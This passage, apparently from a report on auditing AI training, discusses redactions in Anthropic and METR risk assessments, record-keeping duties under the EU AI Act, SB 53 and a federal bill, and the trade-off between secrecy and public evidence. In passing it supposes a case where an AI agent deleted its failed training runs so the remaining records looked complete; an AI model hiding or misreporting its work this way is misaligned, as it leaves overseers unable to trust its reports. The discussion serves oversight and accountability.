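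Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion by trusting the monitoring rather than by relying on the model's limited capabilities. As soon as a more capable model arrives, the argument from limited capabilities fails, and that reader is left relying on monitoring that was never as good as it looked.

A withheld estimate can have a similar effect. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence fits all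 of this, but it would fit an estimate of 1.2 equally well. After seeing the private report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, state that redactions had affected the evidence for them, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This keeps readers from assuming that the investigation was thin because little evidence was published. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust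 METR's judgement where another expert might have disagreed.

Formal rights are a poor guide to how much gets redacted. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing. METR had far more access in the November assessment, yet most of the best evidence was redacted. The most likely reason is that the earlier review worked from a single document, while the later one drew on extensive internal data.

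### What developers must keep

Outsiders can inspect only the records that a company has kept. In early 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development activities and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models. The goal appeared in the safety roadmap that accompanied version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing dangerous capabilities). These records would come close to the protected registry that the filter study needs, but Anthropic described the roadmap's contents as public goals, not binding commitments.

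The EU AI Act imposes the most detailed legal duty to keep and share records. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from and how the developer filtered it, and how much computing power and time the training took. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, must also document their evaluations and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds a standard form for the documentation, and its signatories agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release.

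If the filter were used for a model sold in Europe, this documentation would have to mention it. One sentence would probably be enough, such as "We removed low-quality text with an automatic filter, which improved accuracy in tests." The Act doesn't require the 40 runs, their seeds, the checkpoints or the agent's trace, the records that could show the sentence to be false. It also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the small models in the study would probably fall outside it.

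California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about disclosure. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions. However, the law doesn't require developers to keep the training records behind a report or to get an outside audit.

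The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require more disclosure. Developers of the largest models would have to give the Department of Energy, on request, material that could include their code, training data, weights and details of training. As introduced, the bill leaves developers to decide what to record, so a company whose agent deleted its failed runs could comply fully by handing over the rest.

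| Rule | Training records it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A description of methods, design choices, data and compute | Individual runs, checkpoints, traces and most work before release |
| EU code of practice | The same description on a standard form, kept for ten years | The logs behind the description |
| SB 53 | None directly, but unredacted versions of published documents for five years | Any list of training records to keep, and outside audits |
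| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Code, data, weights and training details, on request | A duty to create or keep experiment logs |

Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary federal agreement, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. A developer could honour that pledge and still have few records for them to inspect.

### Secrecy and public evidence

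Developers have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It said its redactions of METR's November assessment removed information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious concern for anyone worried about the pace of AI development, since a published training method would help every competitor. But nearly any detail about how a model learns could help a competitor somewhat, so the same reason could justify withholding almost anything an auditor finds. This reason would be easier to accept if someone other than the developer decided when it applied.

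Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their judgement. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods in enough detail to test them, and scientists with no financial interest in going faster could join the argument over standards. Readers could also tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one, which is hard when they see only a verdict.

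Cotra also thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to be proved or disproved. That applies to a claim such as "the risk is low", but less to the claims that come up in an audit of training. For example, an evaluator with the grader's inputs can check the claim that no grader saw the model's reasoning in a particular run.

Even Cotra accepts limits on disclosure. The Hugging Face report included an appendix on its methods but not the investigators' prompts or code. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is much more radical and imagines the United States and China jointly regulating AI. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan as letting everyone see roughly anything that one AI researcher could see, and run any experiment that researcher could run. Under such a deal, nobody would need embedded assessors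 to see the filter study. A company that adopted this transparency alone would give its methods to rivals that kept theirs secret.

The usual compromise is to let trusted outsiders inspect the records. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects secrets well, but it leaves the public relying on very few people. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But policymakers can't check the conclusion they are given in a confidential briefing.

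Most of what an audit finds doesn't reveal how to build a better model, so a company could publish more than it does now. For the filter study, it could disclose that the 40 registered runs accounted for 320 GPU-hours, that the scheduler billed 400, and that an outside evaluator had matched every job to an entry or explained the difference. It could keep the training text and the filter's code and threshold private. Cryptographic proofs may eventually let outsiders confirm some facts about private training without trusting an evaluator, but they are still too slow for a study like this one. Disclosure is harder when the evidence is itself the secret, for example when a company can only show that a gain is real by showing how the filter works. In such cases, an outside evaluator should at least be free to say that something is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it.
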